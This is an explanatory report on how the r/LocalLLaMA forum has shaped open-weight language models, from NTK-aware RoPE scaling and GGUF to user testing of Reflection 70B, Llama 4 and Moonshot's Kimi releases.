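# How r/LocalLLaMA has influenced open-weight AI models and public debate about them

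## What r/LocalLLaMA is, how it grew and who draws on it

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the website Reddit where people discuss running and adapting AI language models on their own hardware, which can mean a laptop, a gaming PC or a stack of second-hand server cards. It has been active since March 2023. Members compare new models, post speed measurements, share software they have written and argue about licences and regulation. Two days of posts from June 2025 give the flavour: one member asked whether a 24 GB graphics card would make them happy, another had written a chat program for the PlayStation Vita (a discontinued handheld games console), and another had trained a model to translate Nahuatl into Spanish.

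Members mostly say they run models on their own computers, rather than use ChatGPT, because they want more control. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a University of Texas at Austin study of the forum, found members who wanted to keep their code and private data on their own machines, and members whose work had broken when a company changed its online model without notice. Some wanted models without the refusals that companies train in. Members reached different conclusions about whether running models at home saves money. One worked out that processing 8 billion tokens (word fragments) at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another calculated that an Apple M4 laptop would have to run at full load for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. Both calculations can be right because the first member already owned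 the hardware.

### Weights, engines and the memory problem

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a recipe for combining them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its makers usually don't publish the training data and code, and r/LocalLLaMA members disagree about whether such a model should be called "open source". Lee and colleagues describe purists, who insist that outsiders must be able to rebuild the model from scratch, and pragmatists, who reply that almost nobody could afford to and that the weights are the useful part.

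Running a model's weights requires an inference engine, a program that loads them and produces the model's output one token at a time. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further on new data, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. The maker of the Nahuatl translator, for example, took Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, and trained it further on paired Nahuatl and Spanish text.

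The "27B" stands for 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, and 8 bits to the byte, the weights need

$$27 \times 10^9 \times \frac{16}{8} = 54 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} = 54 \text{ GB}$$

which is more than twice what a 24 GB graphics card holds. At 4 bits each they need about 13.5 GB, and the model fits. Storing the parameters with fewer bits is called quantisation, and most of what hobbyists do with larger models depends on it.

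In a simple version, the software takes a block of, say, 32 weights and picks a step size so that 16 evenly spaced levels cover the block. It then stores a 4-bit level number for each weight and one step size for the block. If the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes level 2, which the engine later reads back as 0.2. Models tolerate many of these small errors, up to a point, and members constantly argue about where that point lies for a given model. Storing a 16-bit step size for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 27-billion-parameter model from 13.5 GB to about 15.2 GB. The engine also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is processing.

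### From a leak to a general forum

The forum takes its name from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta announced in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted the weights as a torrent, so people could download them without applying. In March the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine that could run LLaMA on an ordinary processor with 4-bit weights. By the arithmetic above, this shrank the smallest LLaMA from about 14 GB to about 3.5 GB, small enough for a decent laptop.

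So within weeks many people had a capable model that Meta had not meant them to have and a program to run it, but nobody to ask when it failed, and this became the forum's subject. The posts that Lee and colleagues collected begin on 10 March 2023.

The name has since become somewhat outdated. Lee and colleagues describe a general-purpose hub for every open-weight model that people can run locally, and those models have grown much larger. In January 2026 members were discussing Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. At four bits per parameter it would take up 500 GB, but the actual release takes about 595 GB, according to Latent Space's *Moonshot Kimi K2.5* (2026), because Moonshot quantised only part of the network. Someone still got it running at roughly 22 tokens a second on two top-end Apple desktops, a setup few households have.

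### Members, moderators and the complaint about growth

Dated membership figures are scarce. Lee and colleagues place the forum in the top 1% of all subreddits by size on 28 April 2025. Tokenfeed, a site of short unsigned news summaries, reported in an undated item that the forum had passed 500,000 members. Another undated Tokenfeed item, *r/LocalLLaMA deploys automod to fight the slop it helped create*, puts membership at about 300,000. The higher figure is best treated as an order of magnitude.

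Comment archives are easier to date. One public collection, *LocalLLaMA-comments* on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open-weight models and datasets), holds 1,508,942 comments up to 3 March 2026. Lee and colleagues counted 731,615 up to 30 January 2025, after removing bots, one-word replies and everything that users or moderators had deleted. The total thirteen months later is about twice as large, but some of the difference comes from that filtering, and the two totals alone are not enough to work out how much.

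Growth brought the familiar complaint that newcomers and jokes were crowding out technical discussion. A popular post on the forum, which survives in a summary titled *Community Reflection on r/LocalLLaMA's Shift from Niche Subreddit to Mainstream AI Hub*, asked new members to leave out political outrage, endless debates and AI-generated text. The moderators opened a Discord chat server with a bot for trying out open-weight models. Tokenfeed describes the server as a refuge for the technically minded and adds that a former moderator had deleted an earlier official one.

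The moderators also set a minimum karma (the score Reddit users earn from others' votes) for posting, tightened the rule on self-promotion, and used an automatic filter for most removals. After a week they called the changes a success. User reports of bad posts had fallen sharply, and AI-Radar's *A Cleaner Environment for On-Premise LLMs* relays that long-time contributors and readers of the newest posts noticed the most improvement. This is weak evidence, because one week is short and a filter that removes posts before anyone sees them will reduce reports whether or not the remaining discussion improves. The changes do show that the moderators thought the problem was real.

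Whatever the true member count, it overstates how many people take part, because joining takes one click and Reddit does not remove members who never post. Lee and colleagues found 61,408 distinct commenters over nearly 23 months, including everyone who commented only once. That is about one in eight of 500,000 members, though the comparison is rough because the forum may have had fewer members when their data end. In the threads they sampled for close reading, the median user commented once and three quarters commented at most twice, but the mean was 2.62, so a small group wrote much of the discussion.

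That median covers only the sampled threads, where someone who comments every day elsewhere on the forum could easily appear just once. Across the full corpus, the mean is about 12 comments per commenter. Anyone can read the forum without joining, so the membership count also leaves out some readers. An engineer at an AI company who finds a bug report there but never joins or comments would not appear in any of these figures.

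### What the Texas study can support

Lee and colleagues presented their work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Their corpus has 52,518 posts as well as the 731,615 comments. They used software to convert each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings, and then to group closely clustered posts into topics. This gave 56 topics, of which they judged 23 relevant. They took the most-commented posts from those 23 and removed any that dealt only with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular consumer hardware. The first author then read and labelled the remaining discussions by hand.

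It is unclear how much the first author read. The methods section first gives a count of 134 posts and 2,270 comments, and the 134 matches a later breakdown (55 posts on openness and adoption, 79 on development). But the same section also gives a "final sample" of 124 posts with 14,813 comments. It doesn't explain the differences, though 2,270 may be the number of comments that received a label.

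How the sample was selected matters more than the discrepancy. Posts in the full corpus drew about 14 comments on average, while posts in the sample drew 119. The sample captures the forum's big arguments and celebrated projects but mostly misses the quiet threads where one member helps another fix a driver. The topic software also assigned no topic to 23,123 posts, or 44% of the corpus, though the researchers drew some of their sample from these posts after noticing relevant threads among them. One person did all the labelling, although the team met regularly to challenge the labels. The data end in January 2025, before most of the models that members now run existed.

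The study's examples are therefore good evidence that certain views and habits exist on the forum, but its label counts don't measure what share of members hold a given view.

### Who draws on the forum, and three grades of evidence

Researchers have studied r/LocalLLaMA partly because other researchers recommended it. In 2025 Madiha Zahrah Choksi, Ilan Mandel and Sebastian Benthall published *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, which found that Hugging Face users move from one model to the next as each new release outperforms the last. They called for studies of communities that outlast any single model, and named r/LocalLLaMA as a place to look. Lee and colleagues cite this as one reason they chose to study the subreddit.

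Newsletters use r/LocalLLaMA as a source of news. AI News' *OpenAI releases Deep Research API (o3/o4-mini)* (2025), the issue for 25–26 June 2025, includes a regular recap of the forum and a sister forum, with each thread's score and comment count. Threads in that issue covered Google's release of Gemma 3n and a delay to a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Seven months later, the newsletter had become part of Latent Space and still ran the recap. r/LocalLLaMA is one of many sources for the newsletter, whose January 2026 issue drew on 12 subreddits, 24 Discord servers and 544 Twitter accounts. People who build models also follow the forum. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, vouched for its comments in 2023, and Moonshot has held AMAs there ("ask me anything" threads, in which guests answer users' questions).

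All of this shows that r/LocalLLaMA has an audience, but not that it has changed what anyone does. It helps to separate the evidence into three grades.

Acknowledged influence means that a paper, lab or developer names the forum, or a post on it, as a source of what they did. This is the strongest grade, but thanking a large community is easy and good publicity for a company, and the thanks rarely come with an account of what would have happened otherwise. Credit to a particular post for a particular method is much stronger evidence than general thanks.

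Influence is inferred from timing when a change followed a request or finding on r/LocalLLaMA, but nobody responsible for the change credits the forum. This inference can be wrong because the same people complain in several places at once, so a bug discussed on r/LocalLLaMA has probably reached the developers' own GitHub page within a day. A lab may also have planned the change months before anyone asked for it. The inference is stronger when the change came soon after the post, the detail is unusual and it didn't appear anywhere else. Missing credit is weak evidence against influence, since developers often pick things up from forums without recording where they found them.

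Evidence counts as exposure if it shows that people read or quoted the forum but doesn't show that the forum changed what they did. The AI News recaps fall into this category, as would a journalist's quotation from a thread.

A single request can involve acknowledged influence, exposure and timing at different stages. Lee and colleagues recommend, based on what they read on the forum, that companies make new models work with common inference engines on the day of release. That is acknowledged influence on a paper. If a lab read the paper and did nothing, that would be exposure. If the lab began following the recommendation a month later without comment, the case for influence would rest on timing until somebody there explained the change.

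## Techniques and tools that came out of the forum

The best-documented case of an r/LocalLLaMA post changing AI research is from June 2023, when a member with the username bloc97 posted *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. The original LLaMA could process 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words. The post included a three-line edit to the code that represents each token's position in a text, which extended the limit past 8,000 tokens without retraining the model.

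### How LLaMA keeps track of word order

A language model calculates how strongly one token attends to another by computing a list of numbers for each, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. That sum doesn't depend on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look much the same. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, adds word order by rotating each token's numbers according to its position before the model multiplies them.

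The model splits a list of $d$ numbers into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a dial. For the token at position $m$, it turns arrow $i$ through an angle $m\theta_i$, where

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1, \qquad b = 10{,}000$$

The rotation shared by tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ cancels out, so the result depends only on the distance $m - n$. The model therefore processes a phrase the same way wherever it occurs in the text.

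In LLaMA $d$ is 128, which gives 64 arrows. Arrow 0 turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens, so it separates neighbouring words sharply. Arrow 63 needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn and indicates distance only roughly.

The slow arrows cause the problem with long texts. Arrow 63 turns less than 14 degrees over LLaMA's 2,048-token training context. By token 8,192 it has turned 54 degrees, which is outside the range the model was trained on, and the output becomes incoherent.

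### Two ways to stretch the dial

Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta found one remedy, position interpolation, at about the same time as a hobbyist called kaiokendev. It divides every position by the stretch factor $s$. With $s = 4$, token 8,192 gets the angles that token 2,048 used to have, and every arrow stays within the range seen in training. But neighbouring tokens, which used to differ by 57 degrees on arrow 0, now differ by only 14, so the model needs some fine-tuning to relearn how small distances are represented.

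bloc97's objection was that this squeeze makes it hard for the model to tell the order of tokens that sit close together. The forum post leaves the positions alone and replaces the base $b$ with

$$b' = b \cdot s^{d/(d-2)}$$

For $d = 128$ and $s = 4$, the new base is $10{,}000 \times 4^{128/126}$, or about 40,900. Arrow $i$ slows by a factor of $s^{2i/(d-2)}$, so arrow 0 keeps its speed and arrow 63 slows by a factor of 4, as it does under position interpolation.

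| Tokens per full turn, $s = 4$ | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 25.1 | 6.3 |
| Arrow 32 | 630 | 2,510 | 1,270 |
| Arrow 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

Keeping the fast arrows at their old speed helps because slowing them down would only blur the differences between neighbouring tokens. A longer text brings them no new angles, since arrow 0, for example, already goes round 326 times in 2,048 tokens. The "NTK" in the name stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. bloc97 drew on its result that networks struggle to learn fine detail from an input as simple as a position unless the encoding includes high frequencies.

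bloc97's post reported a small test of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 40 prompts of more than 12,000 tokens. The test measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Without fine-tuning, the new base gave much lower perplexity than position interpolation when both stretched the context by the same factor. bloc97, who had worked out the formula over lunch and credited kaiokendev's project as the inspiration, lacked the time and hardware to test the effect of fine-tuning.

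bloc97 already had to put 8 into the formula to match position interpolation at a factor of 4, because the middle arrows need more slowing than the formula gives them. In training, for example, arrow 50 turned through at most 88 degrees. With the formula set to 4, it reaches 117 degrees by token 8,192, well outside that range, while with the formula set to 8 it reaches only 68. Users therefore had to find a good setting by trial and error.

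### From the post to YaRN

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), published at the end of August, introduced a method that fixed this. It cites the forum post by its full title and Reddit address, presents its method as a development of the post, and derives the post's formula in an appendix.

Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle appear to have written up their own forum ideas in the paper, so its credit to r/LocalLLaMA is less independent than it looks. Their contact addresses begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", and the paper cites r/LocalLLaMA posts by the users bloc97 and emozilla. emozilla's post, which followed bloc97's, proposed "Dynamic NTK", where the stretch factor grows with the text so that short texts aren't distorted. The two appear to have published first on r/LocalLLaMA and may have met there, but the paper doesn't explain how they began working together, so the suggestion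 that they met there is based on the order of events.

The post supplied the central idea that different frequencies need different treatment. YaRN made the treatment explicit by counting how many full turns each arrow makes within the training length. For LLaMA models, arrows that make more than 32 turns keep their speed, those that make less than one turn slow by the full factor $s$, and those in between get a blend of the two. By this rule, 17 of LLaMA's 64 arrows keep their speed, 23 slow fully and 24 get the blend. bloc97 had already proposed this step, called "NTK-by-parts", as a change to Quesnelle's code on GitHub.

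The paper's other addition is a multiplier on the attention scores, $(0.1 \ln s + 1)^2$, which is about 1.3 when $s = 4$. It concentrates the model's attention on the best matches. Peng and colleagues chose the expression by fitting a curve to results from four sizes of LLaMA rather than deriving it.

They also did the training that bloc97 could not afford. After 600 steps of fine-tuning, the limit of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000. Its predictions kept improving up to that length, although no training passage exceeded 64,000 tokens. In another test, they extended the original LLaMA's limit 16-fold with each method, fine-tuned each version equally, and checked how much ability on short texts survived. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%, the unmodified model got 35.7%. Position interpolation left it at 25.9%, the forum's formula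 at 27.7%, NTK-by-parts at 32.7% and full YaRN at 30.0%. YaRN beat NTK-by-parts on two of the other three tests, but most of the gain over the original post seems to come from sorting the arrows rather than from the multiplier.

Sources disagree about how well the original formula works with fine-tuning. cebtenzzre (2023), the developer who added YaRN to llama.cpp, wrote that fine-tuning with it does not converge. Peng and colleagues call the results inferior to position interpolation, but in their own comparison the forum's formula did better on three of four tests. The research group EleutherAI describes the comparison between the two methods as mixed, which fits those results better than calling either method superior.

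### Who took it up

llama.cpp moved first. Within weeks of the post a contributor, jxy, in *Implement customizable RoPE*, proposed letting users set the base and the scale themselves, and listed three sources: kaiokendev's blog, the Meta paper and bloc97's post, with a link. Georgi Gerganov, who runs the project, held the change back at first because new techniques were "popping up by the hour". He merged it on 15 July 2023, after users had reported that it worked on their machines. jxy's rough tests confirmed the awkward detail in the post. A base of 57,200, which should stretch the text about 5.6 times by the formula, gave about 3 times in practice.

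Companies soon adopted these methods, according to Peng and colleagues, who report that Alibaba's Qwen 7B uses Dynamic NTK and Meta's Code Llama uses the NTK-aware method. The evidence for Code Llama is weaker. Meta's engineers raised the base from 10,000 to 1 million and called this "adjusted base frequency". The mathematics is the same, but the idea is simple enough that Meta could have reached it alone, and Peng and colleagues establish only the resemblance and the timing.

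Academic papers have continued to refer to the post. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, a 2024 conference paper, lists NTK-aware scaling and YaRN among the representative ways to extend a model's context window. *LongRoPE2* (2025) cites NTK-aware scaling as "LocalLLaMA, 2023", crediting the forum rather than the person who wrote the post.

### Unfinished work that other members finish

bloc97 posted something useful with an obvious hole in it, and other people filled the hole. Lee and colleagues found the same sequence across many threads. A member shares a partial contribution, commenters point out what is missing, and somebody with the right skills or hardware supplies it.

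Their clearest example is WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tune that combined the training methods of two earlier LLaMA fine-tunes, WizardLM and Vicuna. Its maker published the method and data but could not afford to train it at every size commenters requested. Several other members donated computing time and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, then shared them in quantised form. The forum had brought the request to people with idle graphics cards, which a code repository doesn't do.

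AutoRAG began with a complaint that members kept posting programs for retrieval-augmented generation but nobody could tell which worked best. These programs look up relevant documents and add them to the model's prompt. After a long discussion of how to measure their performance, one commenter built AutoRAG, which tries different set-ups on a user's own documents and picks the best. The developer then shared it on the forum and asked members what they wanted to build with it.

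The developer of PocketPal, an app for running models on a phone, kept the code private at first. Forum readers' enthusiasm for the app led the developer to publish it. llama.cpp's list of related projects now includes PocketPal under the permissive MIT licence.

Lee and colleagues drew these accounts from threads rather than interviews, so they can more easily show that a request came before a change than why the developer made it. Because they sampled busy threads, they would also rarely have included half-finished projects that nobody replied to, which may be far more common.

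An early description of KoboldCpp gives its former name as "llamacpp-for-kobold" and its purpose as connecting llama.cpp to Kobold, an existing interface for writing stories with AI. Lee and colleagues instead present it as a spin-off from llama.cpp by an experienced member who wanted something more stable after updates had repeatedly broken people's model files. The difference shows how a thread can mislead about a tool's origins. Stability did become a selling point, and KoboldCpp's later documentation lists compatibility with all past model files as a feature. In *The KoboldCpp FAQ and Knowledgebase*, the program's developer, Concedo, directs users who need help to GitHub and a KoboldAI chat server, so Concedo evidently had a community outside r/LocalLLaMA to draw on.

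### GGUF and the objection from GitHub

The model files broke because the formats llama.cpp used before GGUF stored a model's settings as unlabelled numbers in a fixed order. A program found the number of layers, for example, by reading the fifth number. Adding a setting could make existing programs misread the file or reject it. GGUF stores each setting with its name and type, so a program can look up the settings it needs and skip any it doesn't recognise.

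Lee and colleagues describe members uniting behind GGUF as the answer to these breakdowns, but the design came from GitHub. philpax set out the proposal there in *ggml : unified file format*, listing five earlier GitHub discussions that it replaced and calling the previous changes of format "pretty messy" for the community. philpax also alerted several people, including Gerganov and the developer of KoboldCpp, as well as TheBloke, a prolific publisher of quantised models. The llama.cpp project introduced the format in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. The title of one forum thread that Lee and colleagues sampled describes GGUF as "almost ready", which suggests that members were waiting for others to finish it.

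This supports a broader objection that r/LocalLLaMA supplied testers and users for software that a small group wrote elsewhere. A llama.cpp developer made much the same point in a forum comment quoted by Lee and colleagues, writing that plenty of people were training models while llama.cpp was "chronically understaffed".

The objection seems right for llama.cpp and GGUF, which would probably exist in much the same form if the forum had never opened. But it understates the role of testers and users. Gerganov merged the RoPE change only after people had tried it, and a file format is of little use until publishers and users switch to it. The objection also doesn't apply to NTK-aware scaling, an idea that appeared on the forum before GitHub developers took it up. Its descendant, YaRN, is included in GGUF. The format's specification, from ggml, the software library underneath llama.cpp, has a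 setting for how a model stretches its context, which can be "none", "linear" or "yarn".

### What download counts can show

People who quantise and repackage other people's models now account for a large share of open-weight model downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once per model per day. Among models created in the final year, the account lmstudio-community drew 16.4% of downloads, more than the Chinese developers DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. Two other repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, drew 5.4% and 2.6%, bringing the total for all three to 24.4%. According to the paper's revised version, the share of quantised models among the most popular downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

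r/LocalLLaMA members do and discuss this kind of work, but the figures don't show how much of it is due to the forum. Hugging Face's logs record which account uploaded a file, but not where the downloader heard about it or where the uploader learned to make it. Some of the traffic has little to do with the forum's main subject, since comfy's most popular files are for image and video generators. The share also depends on who gets credit for a download. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit the maker of the underlying model, and under that rule a quantised copy of a Qwen model from lmstudio-community counts as a Qwen download.

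## How users test new models and how labs respond

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that he "pretty much only" trusted two evaluations of language models, Chatbot Arena and the comments on r/LocalLLaMA. Lee and colleagues cite the remark, along with a Stanford lecture by the researcher Nathan Lambert, as evidence that people in the industry trust the forum's judgement of new models.

The two evaluations work very differently. Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, where a model rated $D$ points below its opponent should win a share of

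$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

According to *China's AI Upstarts*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, GLM 4.6 from the Chinese lab Z.ai ranked 19th on the leaderboard in late 2025, about 65 points behind the leaders. A gap that size means visitors would still prefer GLM 4.6 to the top model about 41% of the time.

r/LocalLLaMA has no such score. Members download a model, try it on their own work and hardware, and argue about the results. Lee and colleagues describe experienced members accusing a poster of picking flattering benchmarks, and others pooling measurements of how one model performed at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits. A more recent example comes from AINews (2026), the newsletter that summarises the forum. A member running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on two workstation graphics cards got 40–48 tokens a second when the model guessed three tokens ahead, and 123–126 when it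 guessed only one, because so many of the longer guesses were wrong. That is very useful to somebody with the same cards, and a general leaderboard wouldn't include it.

A company can't easily tune a model for tests like these because it doesn't know what people will try. But the tests are hard to check, since the tester may have used a bad setting or a heavily quantised copy of the model.

### Reflection 70B

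Karpathy's remark held up fairly well in September 2024. On the 5th, Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that was supposed to check its own answers before giving them. He called it the world's top open-source model. The training data came from Glaive, a start-up he had invested in.

Within days Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, got much lower scores. In its tests, Reflection did worse than the Llama model it was meant to improve on (The Decoder, 2024). Shumer said a faulty upload had mixed the weights of several models, and that the version on a private server worked properly. Artificial Analysis got better results from the private version but could not confirm which model it had tested. Users on Reddit and GitHub examined the public version and thought it behaved more like the older Llama 3 than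 Llama 3.1, according to *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (Tom's Guide).

Users then became suspicious of the private version too. Some of its replies seemed to refer to Claude, Anthropic's closed model, so they thought the server might be passing their questions to Claude and relaying the answers. In a Hugging Face thread, gileneo's *Report*, one commenter blamed a faulty set-up at OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Another replied that OpenRouter only forwarded requests to Shumer's server, and cited the server's hidden instructions and its tokenisation as proof that it was running Claude. Tokenisation can identify a model because different companies' models split words into tokens differently. A tester can ask for a long word, cap the reply at a few tokens and see where the word breaks off.

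Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, published a post-mortem about a month after the launch, along with the weights, training data and test code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets of scores:

| Test | Claimed in September | Chaudhary's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
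| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the test code for inflating the two mathematics scores. He admitted that some of the odd replies could be reproduced but denied using Claude, and said that Shumer had no access to the server. A member of r/LocalLLaMA objected that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that would also call itself Claude. The objection is sound because files published in October can't establish what a private server was running in September, but it doesn't show that he trained such a model. Another member searched the new training data and found many instances of "as an AI language model", a stock phrase that suggested much of the data came from ChatGPT.

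Shumer admitted in October that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). The suspicion about Claude remains unproven. r/LocalLLaMA deserves only part of the credit for exposing the model's shortfall, because people were testing it on several sites at once and Artificial Analysis produced the most prominent early result. VentureBeat mentions the forum only when reporting its users' objections to the post-mortem.

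### Llama 4 and the trouble with Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the other evaluation on Karpathy's list, fared worse. After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it emerged that the version ranked so highly there was not the one people could download. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper that found Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. Several of the researchers who wrote the paper had entered competing models, which gave them an interest in the matter but also explains how they noticed the practice.

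Testing many variants tends to raise a company's best score even if none is better than the others. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each measured rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. When GLM 4.6 ranked 19th, it was 65 points behind the top model, so 20 points would have been worth five or six places if the models were evenly spaced. The site's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. New votes on that model would remove the effect of luck, but the company would still benefit from having picked the variant whose style voters like. Willison mentions bulleted lists and answers of a certain length as examples.

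Willison quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying afterwards that such benchmarks are often skewed towards uses that differ from how ordinary people use Meta's products. Meta denied a separate, unverified rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' test questions.

It is harder to say how much users' own tests hurt Llama 4. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Meta's share of the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied data only for the monthly top ten, so the zero means only that no Meta model ranked there. The share had also peaked three months before Llama 4 came out, and the release that January of DeepSeek's R1, a strong Chinese rival, explains the start of the decline at least as well. People may also have dropped Llama 4 because of their own experience with it, regardless of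 what r/LocalLLaMA thought.

By the end of April, Karpathy had proposed OpenRouter's usage rankings as another evaluation, because its customers have real work to do and money at stake. Willison points out that one very large customer could distort the rankings. The rankings also leave out people who run models at home, so they can't replace the forum's comments.

### What Moonshot said on the forum and what it released

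Moonshot has held two AMAs on r/LocalLLaMA, and its later releases make it possible to compare what users asked for with what they got.

Moonshot held the first AMA in November 2025, a few days after it released Kimi K2 Thinking. Press reports had put the model's training cost at $4.6 million, which would be less than for DeepSeek V3 or OpenAI's GPT-3. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, told the forum that this "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments. The business news service Yicai reported his answer the next day in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025). The AMA thus changed what the press reported about Moonshot, though Yang gave no better figure. This is an example of exposure and doesn't show whether users changed Moonshot's plans.

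The January 2026 AMA is a better test of that, because users asked for something specific. Three Moonshot employees spent three hours answering questions about Kimi K2.5, which the company had released two days earlier. *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (Nuñez, 2026) describes an audience that mostly couldn't run the model.

Members asked for models with 8, 32 or 70 billion parameters. "Requests well received!" one Moonshot employee replied. Another pointed to smaller models the company had already published, and warned that small and large models often need different engineering work. When somebody asked for about 100 billion parameters, the team suggested 200 or 300 billion, a size it thought would stay above a "usability threshold" on many tasks. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB and fits on a 24 GB graphics card, but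 models with 200 or 300 billion parameters take up 100 or 150 GB, far too much for most people in the thread.

Moonshot's next flagship was much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.5. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company published the weights on 27 July 2026. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3.1 Pro followed in October, with hacking material removed from its training data. Moonshot AI again describes the model as "3T-class" in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

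Smaller models don't seem to have followed either. vLLM, an inference engine common on servers, lists seven Moonshot models, and the only small one is Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters. It was released on 30 October 2025, before both AMAs, according to Featherless' *Kimi Linear 48B A3B Instruct* (2025). Moonshot's collections on Hugging Face, shown alongside Moonshot AI's *Kimi-VL-A3B*, contain a few other small models, including ones for images and audio, but nothing between 200 and 300 billion parameters. After K3 came out, the Hugging Face user AsThirtyThree was still asking for a version with 14 or 27 billion parameters in *Do you planning to make distill versions*.

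The AMA did preview K3's design accurately. Asked about linear attention, an employee said that Kimi Linear would "likely" be part of it. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the millionth token needs about a million comparisons, and data on all the earlier tokens must stay in memory. Linear attention replaces that growing record with a fixed-size summary, which the model updates as it reads. K3 uses linear attention in three of every four attention layers, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Only the fourth layer's record keeps growing, so as texts get longer, the memory needed approaches a quarter of what ordinary attention would use. Kimi Linear cut this memory by up to 75%.

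Moonshot already had this plan when members learned about it, so the forum doesn't deserve credit for it. The company had published the method before either AMA, and one employee said in January that the team had spent months getting it to work at larger sizes.

In the AMA, a member asked why K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Moonshot's team said this happened when users left the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) empty, and blamed recent programming text from the internet, which often mentions Claude. Moonshot had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, but this one is plausible. It means that a model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that it is Claude, which also bears on Reflection 70B. Tokenisation is a better test, because text about Claude in the training data doesn't change how a model splits words.

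### Other reasons for releasing a model

Competition explains Moonshot's choices better than forum requests do. K2.5 and then K2.6 led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' overall index until Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook them in June 2026. K3 regained the lead, 57 to 51, and three days after it launched, Alibaba previewed a rival with 2.4 trillion parameters. A lab facing such competition has a strong reason to put its computing power into the largest model it can train.

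Labs that want developers to build on their models have reason to release small ones even without requests from Reddit, because small models spread further. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for roughly 75% of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including Moonshot. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, so these figures overstate the number of people involved. Largely because of Qwen, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models.

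In the Cognitive Revolution episode, recorded in October 2025, Zixuan Li, who manages Z.ai's partnerships, gave a commercial reason for publishing weights: many American companies won't send data to a Chinese firm's servers, but they may run its model on their own. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 but switched to open weights after DeepSeek showed that a lab could become famous by giving a model away and still sell access to it. Li said the company tracks discussion on Reddit, but did not credit any particular thread or request with changing a model.

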